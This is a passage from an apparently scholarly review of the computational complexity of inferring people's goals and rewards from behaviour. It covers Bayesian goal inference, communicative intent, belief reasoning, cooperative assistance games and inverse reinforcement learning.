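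The distinction between joint and posterior probability also matters for the row that the 2013 analysis left open. Zeppi and Blokpoel thought it prudent to assume that a small 1−p is not enough by itself. If p is a joint probability, a small 1−p is enough, because fewer than 1/p partial combinations remain at each stage, however many values the goals have. Extending each combination requires trying at most g values, all of which the input lists. If p is a posterior probability, bounding g as well does not help, because Valiant and Vazirani's formulas need only the values true and false.

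### Why more observations need not help

Goal inference stays hard even when the observer has a long record of behaviour. Blokpoel and colleagues showed this using the parameter 1/T, where T is the length of the record, so that 1/T is small when the record is long. Their proof lengthens the record with dummy actions that do not depend on any goal. If the office worker brushes his teeth every night whatever his goals are, watching him do it for a year does not make the puzzle of the dinner and the party any easier.

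Informative actions can also make inference harder. An action that depends on three goals adds a clause to the formula, which may rule out some combinations but also links goals that the observer could otherwise have considered separately. Each action that the person's goals don't fully determine also lowers the joint probability that the search for probable answers relies on. If every action had probability 0.9 given the person's true goals, 100 actions would multiply the joint probability by about 0.00003. The observer can partly offset this by dividing each action's probabilities by the highest probability that any combination of goals gives that action, which doesn't change the ranking of the combinations.

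The 2010 supplement claims that inference is hard even with a single observed action. Its proof encodes the whole formula in that action, which the person performs only if his wants satisfy every clause. But the proof doesn't count the size of the action's probability table, which needs a row for each of the 2^|G| combinations of wants. Removing unneeded arrows repairs the main proof but not this one, because the action depends on every want, so the reduction fails. If the table were given and the wants were independent, the problem would be easy relative to the table's size. The observer could read through the table once, multiply each entry by the prior probability of its row, and keep the combination with the highest product. Kwisthout likewise describes merging many variables into one, the encoding that Blokpoel rejected, as a way to "cheat" on complexity results.

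The claim does hold under other assumptions. One action is enough to make inference hard if the input can describe an action by a short rule, such as the formula itself, instead of a full table. It is also enough if goals can depend on one another, which the general framework in the supplement allows. Kwisthout proved that finding the most probable explanation is NP-hard even if the observer sees only one variable, every variable has two values, and none depends directly on more than two others. His construction adds a variable for each "and", "or" and "not" in the formula. Each of these variables passes its result to the next, and the observer sees only the last one. In terms of goals, the office worker's basic wants would give rise to further wants, and those to others, until one final want decides whether he acts.

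With independent goals and full tables, inference from a single action is easy, but a small number of actions is still not enough for fixed-parameter tractability. The dinner example also shows this if the colleague gives each of the 1,000 employees a ten-digit binary number and replaces each chair's goal variable with ten yes-or-no variables, one per digit. She now has 50 two-valued goals and still has ten observed actions. Each action depends on the 20 digits of two guests, so its table has about a million rows for the goals, roughly as many as there were pairs of employees before. Inference is just as hard as it was, although both |A| and g are small. This confirms the second row of the table of results without the oversized tables. Choosing guests by the digits of their numbers is unrealistic, so the example shows what the model allows more than how people plan dinner parties.

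### Many goals that seldom interact

The number of possible goals can also make a problem look harder than it is. Suppose the office worker has 100 possible wants, ten in each of ten areas, such as his job, his garden and his children's school. If no action depends on wants from more than one area, his colleague can infer his wants in each area separately. She checks 1,024 combinations for each area, or 10,240 in all, instead of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for all 100 wants together. If a wish to save money affects every area, she repeats the process twice, once assuming he has this wish and once assuming he does not.

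Treewidth captures this kind of structure. Since the observer sees every state and action, she can leave them out of the graph and join two goals whenever they influence the same action. In the example, a tree decomposition with ten bags of eleven goals each is enough (the ten from one area, plus saving money), so the treewidth is at most 10. In the 2010 supplement, Blokpoel and colleagues treated the number of goals as the only thing that raises treewidth. That is right if every action depends on every goal, as in their drawing, but not if the network omits unnecessary arrows.

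The bag-by-bag algorithm cannot cope with high treewidth, and *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) proves that no other method can do so for arbitrary networks if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c greater than 1, every algorithm for 3SAT takes at least about cⁿ steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because an algorithm for 3SAT that took 2 to the power ∛n steps would refute it without making P equal to NP (Kwisthout, 2015, *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*).

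The proof starts from constraint satisfaction, the problem of giving each variable a value so that every restriction on a pair of variables holds. In the dinner example, the chairs are the variables and every pair has a restriction. Dániel Marx had shown that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, low treewidth is close to necessary for solving such problems quickly. Kwisthout and colleagues turned each constraint problem into a Bayesian network with one variable for each original variable, one for each restriction, and others that check whether all the restrictions hold together. A single variable that depended on all the restrictions would have to share a bag with every one of them, so the treewidth could become large even if the original problem had a simple structure. They therefore spread the check along the tree of bags, which adds at most three to the treewidth. A fast algorithm for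 networks of high treewidth would then also solve constraint problems of high treewidth quickly, which Marx had ruled out under the hypothesis.

If w is the treewidth, no algorithm can solve all networks in time f · n^o(w/log w), where n is the network's size and f depends only on its graph. The bag-by-bag method needs an exponent of about w+1, because the number of values g may be as large as the input. The two exponents differ by only a logarithmic factor.

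The theorem concerns computing a probability in arbitrary networks, though Kwisthout later extended it to finding the most probable explanation. Kwisthout and colleagues left open whether some special structure might allow faster algorithms. The networks in goal inference have a special structure, but it does not remove the difficulty. Any constraint problem translates into goals and observed actions, with one goal for each variable and one action for each restriction, as in the dinner example. Marx's bound then applies to the treewidth of the goals without further construction.

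The bound requires goals with many values. It allows the running time to include any factor that depends on the drawing alone, and with two-valued goals that factor could cover a search through all the combinations. Even with two-valued goals, the hardest problems take time exponential in |G| if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, because a 3SAT formula with n variables can be turned into a goal inference problem with n yes-or-no goals. The base of the exponential may be well below 2, so a better algorithm could handle more goals than checking every combination allows, but each additional goal would still multiply the time.

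The bag-by-bag method may also run out of memory, since the table for a bag of 31 yes-or-no goals has about two billion rows. Based on a recent conjecture, Bodlaender and colleagues suggest that any deterministic algorithm for computing probabilities in Bayesian networks needs memory that grows exponentially with treewidth.

Low treewidth is enough only because the observer in this model either sees each variable or tries to infer it. Suppose the colleague does not know how tired the office worker was each evening and is not trying to infer it. For every combination of wants, she then has to add up the probabilities of his behaviour over all the ways his tiredness might have varied. Kwisthout reports that with such hidden variables, finding the most probable combination is NP-hard even for some networks with a treewidth of at most 2. It becomes tractable if the treewidth is low and the best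 combination has a high joint probability with what she saw.

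## Does it help if the person is trying to be understood?

So far, the office worker hasn't cared what his colleague concludes from his evenings, but people often choose their actions so that someone else will interpret them correctly. Scholars disagree about how hard it is to infer intentions in such cases. Some neuroscientists think the brain reads a communicator's intention directly from his movements, which would make the problem easy. Stephen Levinson has argued that it is intractable in principle, because any signal could express indefinitely many intentions. Van Rooij and colleagues thought the difficulty depends on the situation, and they extended inverse planning to find out how.

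### Senders and receivers

Their model divides a person's goals into practical ones, such as getting warm, and communicative ones, which are about getting an observer to understand something. For example, someone driving at night may want to stay on his route and also tell another driver that her lights are off.

In the Receiver problem, the observer knows the Bayesian network and sees every action and state. She must find the most probable combination of communicative goals, but need not work out the practical ones. In the Sender problem, the person knows both kinds of goals and must find a sequence of actions that serves the practical goals and would lead a receiver to infer exactly the communicative ones. He tests a sequence by simulating the receiver. (The formal definition asks for the sequence that is most probable given the practical goals, and also requires the receiver to read it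 correctly. Taken literally, this leaves the sender almost nothing to choose. The sensible reading is that he picks the most probable sequence among those she would read correctly.)

Van Rooij and colleagues proved that both problems are NP-hard. The result for the receiver is unsurprising, because her problem without practical goals is ordinary goal inference. Practical goals make her problem even harder, although she does not have to infer them.

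### Why leaving goals out makes inference harder

At an office dinner, the worker puts on his coat. He would do this if he wanted to get warm, if he wanted to tell his colleague that it was time to leave, or both, but not otherwise. Before he did it, she thought he wanted to get warm with probability 0.5 and had the message for her with probability 0.4, independently. The joint probabilities of his goals and the coat are:

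| | Wants to get warm | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to tell her it is time to leave | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Has nothing to tell her | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The most probable combination is that he wants to get warm and has nothing to tell her. But if she only wants to know whether he has a message, she should conclude that he does, because the two combinations with a message have a total probability of 0.4, against 0.3 without one. She would get this wrong if she took the most probable combination and ignored the part about getting warm.

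The MAP ("maximum a posteriori") problem is to find the best values for some variables after summing over the others. The sum is trivial with one practical goal, but with 20 yes-or-no practical goals it covers 1,048,576 combinations for each possible message. The receiver needs that total to score even one proposed message, whereas an observer looking for the best complete combination can score any proposed one by multiplying a few numbers.

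James Park and Adnan Darwiche proved in 2004 that the yes-or-no version of the MAP problem is complete for the class NP^PP. PP contains problems of deciding whether more than half of an exponentially long list of cases pass a quick test. NP^PP contains problems that a computer could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with a subroutine for PP. Kwisthout describes two compounding sources of difficulty, since there may be exponentially many answers to choose from and exponentially many terms to add up for each. Park and Darwiche also showed that the problem is in NP if the number of variables left out grows only logarithmically with the network's size, because each sum then has a manageable number of terms.

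The adding up can make the receiver's problem hard even when there is only one possible message. Suppose the worker has told his colleague that if he ever wants to talk to her in private, he will go to Monday's dinner and turn down Tuesday's party. If he wants to talk, he does both, whatever else he wants. If he doesn't want to talk, he does both only if his five other wants satisfy the two clauses from the earlier example, as 24 of the 32 combinations do. So she sees him do both with probability 1 if he wants to talk and 0.75 if he doesn't. If q is the prior probability that he wants to talk, she should conclude that he does when q is greater than 0.75 × (1−q), which is true when q is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

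This tipping point depends only on how many combinations satisfy the clauses. Anyone with a fast algorithm for the Receiver problem could therefore count those combinations by running it with different values of q to find the tipping point by repeated halving. For n wants, n+1 runs are enough, so five wants need at most six. The same method would count the solutions of any 3SAT formula, and computer scientists believe that counting them is much harder than finding one.

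### What a sender can do about it

Van Rooij and colleagues then asked which restrictions make the two problems tractable. Here p is the probability of the best combination of communicative goals, and "actions" means the number of actions in the sequence.

| Problem | What stays small | Fixed-parameter tractable? |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Practical goals and communicative goals | Yes |
| Receiver | Practical goals and 1−p | Yes |
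| Receiver | Communicative goals | No |
| Receiver | 1−p | No |
| Sender | Practical goals and communicative goals | No |
| Sender | Practical goals, communicative goals and actions | Yes |
| Sender | Practical goals, 1−p and actions | Left open |

Apart from the open case, no other combination of the parameters they examined helps unless it includes one of the tractable sets.

The private talk example shows why having few communicative goals is not enough for the receiver. A small change to the example shows that a fairly probable message is not enough either. Suppose that half the time the worker has another want that would make him do both things anyway. What she sees then has a probability of at least one half even if he does not want to talk, so the tipping point lies between 1/3 and 1/2. Near the tipping point, the better answer has a joint probability of at least about a third, but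 which answer is better still depends on the number of solutions.

The tractable cases for the receiver have the same conditions as in goal inference. Each goal must have few possible values, and p must be a joint probability, as in Kwisthout's matching theorem for the MAP problem. A small 1−p is therefore a stronger condition than the signal of low ambiguity that van Rooij and colleagues describe.

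In the sender's tractable case, a simple algorithm lists the possible sequences of actions and simulates how the receiver would read each one. With four actions available at every step, there are 1,024 sequences of five steps but about 10¹² of twenty. The number of available actions therefore has to be small as well. It is unclear whether the problem would stay tractable with a small 1−p instead of a small number of communicative goals, because a sender searching for a clear signal also has to simulate how the receiver would read many unclear ones.

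A person who wants to be understood can thus help most by briefly setting aside his practical goals. The receiver then has nothing to add up, and the inference is easy as long as the person conveys only a few things at a time. He can also choose actions that each reveal a single goal, which makes the inference easy for the same reason as in the early bedtime example.

Van Rooij and colleagues predict that communication will become slow or error-prone once two of these three quantities are large: the number of practical goals, the number of communicative goals, and 1−p. Their theorems suggest that a large number of practical goals could be enough by itself. They propose to test the predictions with games in which players must communicate without shared conventions.

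### Beliefs about beliefs

The sender in this model simulates a receiver who does not simulate him in return. Real people often add another level. The worker may know that his colleague knows he is never cold, and rely on this when he puts on his coat. Many cognitive scientists have suspected that this nesting is what makes reasoning about other minds intractable. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) tested this suspicion mathematically in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*.

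The input to the Dynamic Belief Update problem is an initial situation, a series of events, and a statement about who believes what. The task is to decide whether the statement is true after the events. A standard test for children has this form. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is whether Sally believes the marble is in the basket.

The initial situation consists of possible worlds and a record of which worlds each person considers possible. A person believes whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible. Similarly, each step of change consists of the events that may have happened, the conditions under which each can happen, what each changes, and a record of which events each person considers possible. For Sally, the two events are that the marble stays put and that Anne moves it. The update pairs every world with every event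 that could happen in it. If each step has up to e events, the number of worlds can grow by a factor of eᵘ over u steps.

Van de Pol and colleagues proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains both NP and NP^PP. The proof encodes statements such as "for every value of x there is a value of y that makes this formula true". For each variable, it introduces a person who cannot tell apart two situations that differ only in that variable. "Xavier believes" then expresses "for every value of x", and "Yvonne considers it possible" expresses "there is a value of y".

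They examined seven parameters, which were the number of people, the number of basic facts, the size of the events' conditions, the number of events per step, the number of steps, the length of the statement, and its depth of nesting. Limiting the depth does not make the problem tractable, because it is NP-hard even with one person and statements of the form "she believes that...", with no beliefs about beliefs. It becomes tractable if both the number of steps and the number of events per step are small, but neither is enough alone. With two events per step, three steps multiply the number of worlds by at most eight, while thirty can multiply it by about a billion.

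Two combinations remain open. One is few people, few facts and small conditions. The other is few facts, small conditions, a short statement and few steps. If either turns out to be intractable, limiting the depth as well might make it tractable.

People do find nested beliefs difficult, and in several studies their performance dropped sharply from the fourth level onward. Van de Pol and colleagues point out that this may reflect limits of working memory rather than computational complexity. Their problem has no probabilities and concerns beliefs instead of wants, so it does not settle how hard it is to infer nested goals. But it suggests that a machine tracking what its user thinks it knows would have more difficulty with a long series of events it cannot see clearly than with an extra level of nesting.

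### Assistance games

The observers so far only watch, but in an assistance game the observer is a machine that also acts, and it receives the same reward as the person. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The machine starts with probabilities for the values θ could take, which form the set Θ. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues defined these games in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), partly because ordinary IRL assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. A person who is trying to be understood may act differently, since making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it.

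In their example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a machine watches. The machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1−θ, and the machine initially considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person ignored the machine, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a machine that expected this would conclude only that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50.

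If the person makes one of each and gets 50 of each in return, the result is worth 51 whatever θ is, while making only staples throughout is worth 92 × (1−θ). The person therefore does best to make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). In simulations with 500 random reward functions on a grid, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a learner served the person better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones.

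A person who tries to teach the machine gives it better evidence, but the two then have to plan around each other. When two players share a reward but have different information, finding their best pair of strategies is NEXP-complete in general, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games are easier, because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not. They converted the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent makes a series of choices without seeing the full state of the world.

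This agent is an imaginary coordinator that chooses, at each step, an action for the machine and a rule specifying the person's action for each possible θ. The hidden state is just the state of the world together with θ, and the machine needs to remember only its current probabilities for θ. But POMDPs are hard to solve. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning a limited number of steps ahead in one is PSPACE-complete.

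The coordinator also has far too many rules to choose from. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) describes a cooking game in which a person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. At each step, she and a robot each add one of three ingredients or nothing. With four actions and two recipes, there are 4² = 16 possible rules for the person. Combined with the robot's four actions, that gives the coordinator 64 options per step. With ten recipes, there would be about 4.2 million.

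Malik and colleagues found that the coordinator does not have to consider these rules. The standard algorithm plans backwards from the last step, so it has already computed how the robot would respond later to anything the person does now. It can therefore calculate her best action for each recipe directly, and then only has to compare the robot's four actions. They proved that the result is still optimal and that each step of the algorithm is faster by a factor equal to the number of rules. The method also works for people who make mistakes, as long as the probability of each action depends only on its expected value, as it does in Baker's model of noisy planning.

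The algorithm still has to calculate the person's action for every value of θ. If θ stands for 20 yes-or-no wants, it has more than a million possible values, so the exponential growth from ordinary goal inference remains. The number of possible robot plans also grows quickly. A three-step plan must specify what the robot does at the start, after each of the person's four possible actions, and after each of the 16 possible pairs of actions. With four options for each of these 21 decisions, there are about 4.4 × 10¹² plans before the algorithm discards the bad ones.

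### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. An assistant that does not know the design helps by placing and breaking blocks. Both players gain a point for every correct change and lose a point for every incorrect one.

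Laidlaw and colleagues looked for an approximate solution to the game. They fixed a model of how people build and trained a neural network to assist a simulated builder who follows it. The network estimates what the house will look like, what the builder will do next, how promising the situation is and which actions are worth considering. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, uses these estimates to try out sequences of actions. During training, the search improves the network's choices, and the network's predictions are compared with the finished game.

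For each of the 1,100 positions, the network gives a probability for each type of block, so the algorithm works with 11,000 numbers instead of listing all 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. These numbers are enough to score an action, because the points for placing or breaking a block depend only on what belongs in that position. The size of the goal space is therefore a poor measure of how hard this game is. The parts of the goal hardly interact in the reward, as with wants in separate areas of life, and a person who places a block directly reveals part of the design.

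Laidlaw and colleagues compared the assistant with others that they trained by PPO, a standard method of reinforcement learning that does not separate predicting the goal from acting on it. These are averages over 1,000 games with houses that the assistants had not seen in training and a simulated person who imitates human players:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
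|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best variant of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

After training, AssistanceZero does just as well if it skips the search and acts on the network's first choice. The heavy computation therefore happens once, during training, rather than each time someone needs help.

The choice of human model mattered too. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people. Models that simply pursue the reward predicted these people's actions poorly and completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people completed 25%. The model they chose combines planning with imitation of the recordings. It predicted people's actions well and built at about their speed.

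They then tested the resulting assistant with real people, who built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the expert. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero broke the remaining misplaced blocks after they had broken one or two.

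These results lack guarantees like those of Malik and colleagues, since no theorem limits how wrong the network's predictions can be. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses. The assistant learned to respond to one fixed model of a person, and that model did not learn to teach it. Someone who signals in a way that the model never does may confuse the assistant, even if another person would easily understand the signal.

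## When can a reward function be computed from behaviour?

So far, the observers have chosen among possible goals. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer instead looks for numerical rewards that would make the person's behaviour optimal. These rewards are easy to compute as long as there are few enough states to list.

### Rewards as linear inequalities

Suppose the office worker can be at the office (state 1) or at home (state 2), and at each step he can stay where he is or go to the other place. He always goes home and then stays there. R(1) and R(2) are the rewards for a step in each state, and a discount factor γ of 0.9 makes each step count for nine tenths as much as the one before. Staying at home for good is worth R(2) × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...), or 10 × R(2). Spending one step at the office and then going home is worth R(1) + 9 × R(2). His behaviour is optimal only if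 10 × R(2) is at least R(1) + 9 × R(2), which simplifies to R(2) ≥ R(1). His behaviour reveals nothing else about the rewards. (Even equal rewards fit, as they fit any behaviour.)

Ng and Russell derived such inequalities for any number of states. If a₁ is the action that the person takes in each state, then for every other action a:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is the list of rewards. P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under a₁ and a, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying R by (I − γP₁)⁻¹ gives the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward from there if the person keeps taking a₁. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the person's action leads to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to.

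With 100 states and four actions, there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible policies (rules that specify an action for each state), but only 300 inequalities, one for each alternative action in each state. Satisfying them is enough to make the person's policy optimal, because if another policy were better, changing the action in a single state would already be an improvement. Finding rewards that satisfy these linear inequalities is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Ng and Russell also used a linear program to choose among the solutions, preferring small rewards that make the person's actions clearly better than the alternatives.

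This is consistent with the proof that inferring several goals is NP-hard, because IRL is an easier problem. The office worker went to Monday's dinner because 1.5 + G1 − G2 − G3 was at least zero, where G1 is wanting to please his boss, G2 wanting to save money and G3 wanting more sleep. That too is a linear inequality. If each want must be 0 or 1, finding wants that satisfy many such inequalities solves the logic puzzle. If each want can have any strength from 0 to 1, setting them all to one half satisfies every inequality of this kind, even if the puzzle has no solution. A linear program can find strengths quickly because there is no need to work out which wants are present. Whether its answer is useful depends on whether the person's wants vary in strength.

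### People who fall short of the best

The inequalities assume that the person behaves optimally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption but keeps the problem linear. It assumes that the observer knows, for each of several people, a limit ε on how far that person's total reward falls short of the best possible total. The linear program gets an extra unknown for each state, which must be at least as large as the best total reward obtainable from that state. One inequality per person requires the best total from the start to exceed that person's own total by at most ε. Setting ε to zero is equivalent to assuming that the person is optimal.

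Watching another person can only narrow the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the observer can sometimes recover rewards that would make an ideal person's behaviour optimal, even if nobody she watches behaves nearly that well. This requires every seriously wrong reward function to make someone she watches look worse than that person's limit allows. They also construct cases where two common methods keep making a substantial error while theirs makes almost none. One method assumes that people choose better courses of action exponentially more often, and the other relies on rankings of the people.

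The main weakness of this approach is that the assumed limits on how far people fall short of the best may be wrong. If the observer believes that someone is at most 5% short when he is really 20% short, she may exclude the true reward function. It is also hard to know how far people fall short without already knowing a good deal about what they want.

When several rewards fit the observed behaviour, a machine acting in a new environment needs a way to choose a policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three. The machine can plan with any reward that fits, which is easy but often generalises badly. It can look for the policy that does best under the least favourable of the possible rewards, which is generally hard to compute. Or it can plan with an average of the possible rewards, for which the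 paper derives an explicit formula.

### When the states do not fit in a list

Besides his location, the office worker's situation may include whether he is tired, whether it is raining, whether his boss is in town and whether he has eaten. With 30 such yes-or-no features, there are 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion. With four actions, Ng and Russell's linear program has about a billion unknowns and more than three billion inequalities, and each further feature doubles both. The program can still be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of features, as in the encoding of goals that Blokpoel rejected.

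A shorter description might give the reward as a weighted sum of the 30 features and list which features each action changes. The observer then has only 30 unknown weights to find, but she still has to compare the person's behaviour with everything else he could have done. With a billion states, she cannot write out all the comparisons.

Many IRL methods guess a reward, compute the best policy for it, compare that policy with what the person did, adjust the guess, and repeat. Each round requires solving a planning problem, so these methods are feasible only if planning is.

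Even checking a single proposed reward function can be as hard as planning. Suppose the office worker takes 11 steps to get ready for a trip, and the proposed reward function subtracts a point for every step until he is ready. This explains his behaviour only if he could not have been ready in 10. We can put any question about whether a plan of k steps exists into this form by adding a route of k+1 steps to the problem and supposing that the person took it. A fast algorithm for checking reward functions could therefore also solve planning problems quickly.

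### Which planning problems are tractable?

*The Complexity of Planning Revisited* (Bäckström, Chen and colleagues, 2012) analyses planning with plan length, k, as the parameter. In this version of the problem, a state consists of variables. Each action can be taken only when certain conditions hold, and it sets some variables to new values. The question is whether at most k actions can lead from a given start to a given goal.

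| Restriction on the problem | Ordinary complexity | With plan length as the parameter |
|---|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete | W[2]-complete |
| Variables have only two values | PSPACE-complete | W[2]-complete |
| Each action changes only one variable | PSPACE-complete | W[1]-complete |
| At most one action sets a variable to any given value | NP-hard | Fixed-parameter tractable |

The class W[2] contains W[1] and is probably larger, so the first three rows are all fixed-parameter intractable if FPT ≠ W[1]. The museum puzzle shows why short plans can be hard to find. Suppose each action posts a guard at one junction, which makes that junction and its neighbours safe. Some plan of k actions makes the whole museum safe exactly when k guards are enough, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for planning would also give one for Dominating Set. (Bäckström and colleagues used a closely related puzzle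 called Hitting Set.) The order of the actions does not matter, so the difficulty lies in choosing a few of them from a long list.

In the last row of the table, the planner has far fewer choices. If the lights are off, the goal requires them to be on, and only one action turns them on, the plan must include that action. The planner can then apply the same reasoning to that action's conditions, and so on back to the start. But the proven bound on the size of this search is about 3 × 10⁴⁵ for a plan of only five steps, so fixed-parameter tractability does not by itself make a method practical. A standard planning algorithm is also fixed-parameter tractable, without modification, under a weaker restriction in which each action has only a few conditions and only a few actions have the same effect. Bäckström and colleagues note that many practical problems, such as planning deliveries, fit this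 description, which may explain why planners often do better than the worst case suggests.

Short plans are also easy to find if there are few actions, because the planner can try every sequence, as the sender did with his signals. This method does not work for the museum puzzle, because the puzzle needs a separate action for every junction.

Another common way to handle a huge number of states is to assume that the value of an action is a weighted sum of known features. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) shows that this assumption may not be enough. Even if it holds for every policy in a certain large class, and the computer can simulate any action in any state, finding a policy that comes within 0.05 of the best one in the class is NP-hard. Efficient methods exist if the assumption holds for every possible policy.

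### How much data does IRL need?

The colleague inferring what the office worker wanted had enough data but might not have had enough time to compute the answer. IRL can lack data even when the computation is easy. An algorithm must at least read its data, so a problem that requires an enormous number of observations also requires an enormous amount of time.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound on the data needed to find the feasible set, which contains all the reward functions that make a person's behaviour optimal. Up to a constant factor, any algorithm that succeeds in every environment needs, in the worst case, at least

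(H³SA / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

samples, where:

- S is the number of states and A the number of actions;
- H is the horizon, the number of steps before the task ends;
- ε is the accuracy, the largest error allowed in any single reward;
- δ is the probability with which the algorithm may fail.

If the effects of actions are the same at every step, H² replaces H³. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples, as does doubling the number of states once S is much larger than log(1/δ). With 30 yes-or-no features, there are 2³⁰ states, so S² alone is more than 10¹⁸.

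Each sample in this bound is a trial of the environment, in which the learner picks a state and an action and sees what happens next. The bound assumes that the learner already knows what the person does in every state. The learner needs the trials to find out where the person's other options lead, because his choice reveals little without that knowledge. Metelli and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly tight, since a learner who tries every action in every state equally often needs only slightly more samples.

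If the learner does not know the person's policy, she also has to observe him. One observation of each state is enough if he always does the same thing there and his policy does not change over time. But if he sometimes varies his actions, she has to find even the rare ones, because an optimal person takes an action only if no other is better. If he may take some actions as rarely as 1% of the time, and she accepts a 5% risk of failure, the bound is about 75 observations per state.

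Small errors in the estimate of the environment can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose the office worker cares only about where he eats, and he lets a friend choose between an Italian and a Thai restaurant instead of tossing a coin. If the friend picks the Italian one 50.1% of the time, the worker likes Italian food at least as much as Thai. If the true figure is 49.9%, the same choice implies that he likes Thai food at least as much as Italian. Metelli and colleagues use a similar example to show that if rewards can depend only on the state, a nearly perfect estimate of the environment may still give a badly wrong set of rewards.

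### Grading rewards instead of finding the exact set

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) proved in *Reward Compatibility* that a learner who does not know the person's policy must, in the worst case, observe the person at least S times to find the exact feasible set, where S is the number of states. This holds even if the rewards and the effects of actions depend linearly on a small number, d, of known features.

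The proof can be retold using a choice between tea and coffee. A woman visits 1,000 cafés equally often and orders either tea or coffee in each. Tea has the same reward θ everywhere, somewhere between −1 and 1, and coffee has a reward of 0. If she orders tea in every café, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If she orders coffee in just one café and tea in the rest, θ must be 0, because any other value would make at least one of her orders a mistake. An observer who has seen her order tea in 999 cafés therefore can't tell whether θ must be 0 or could be anything from 0 to 1.

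This difficulty comes from treating one odd order as proof that she is indifferent. Lazzati and colleagues propose to grade each reward function by how far the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible under it. In their example, someone eats a muffin when he could have had cake or soup. Two reward functions both give 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup, but one gives 0.99 for the muffin and the other gives 0. The exact method rejects both equally, whereas under the proposed grading the first is off by only 0.01 and the second by 1.

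If the woman orders coffee in one café out of 1,000, a reward of 1 for tea is off by only 0.001. About 740 randomly chosen visits are enough to estimate how often she orders tea to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, whether there are 1,000 cafés or a billion. That estimate lets the observer grade every possible θ to within 0.05. Lazzati and colleagues prove a similar result for longer tasks. They show that the amount of data needed grows with the number of states in general, but only with d if rewards and the effects of actions are linear in d features.

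The method only evaluates proposed rewards, so searching over possible rewards is a separate task. It also requires the learner to explore the environment. If she only has recordings of a person who never tries a certain action, she may not be able to tell whether he was right to avoid it, even with unlimited recordings.

### Planning less far ahead

A shorter planning horizon reduces computation. With a discount factor of 0.99, the usual planning method, used in Baker's thesis, takes about 690 rounds of updates to shrink the error a thousandfold, compared with 66 for a discount factor of 0.9.

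Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) report in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a horizon shorter than the person's own often gives better results faster. They tested two IRL methods, one of them based on Ng and Russell's linear program, on four kinds of grid world. The simulated expert always used a discount factor of 0.99. Each method learned a reward from a limited number of the expert's actions, using various discount factors, with lower factors giving shorter horizons. Xu and colleagues then counted the states in which the resulting policy differed from the expert's. The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks and for every amount of data. With little data, the number of errors typically fell at first as the horizon grew and then rose sharply. A learner can find a good horizon by setting aside a fifth of the data and testing which discount factor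 best predicts the expert's actions in it.

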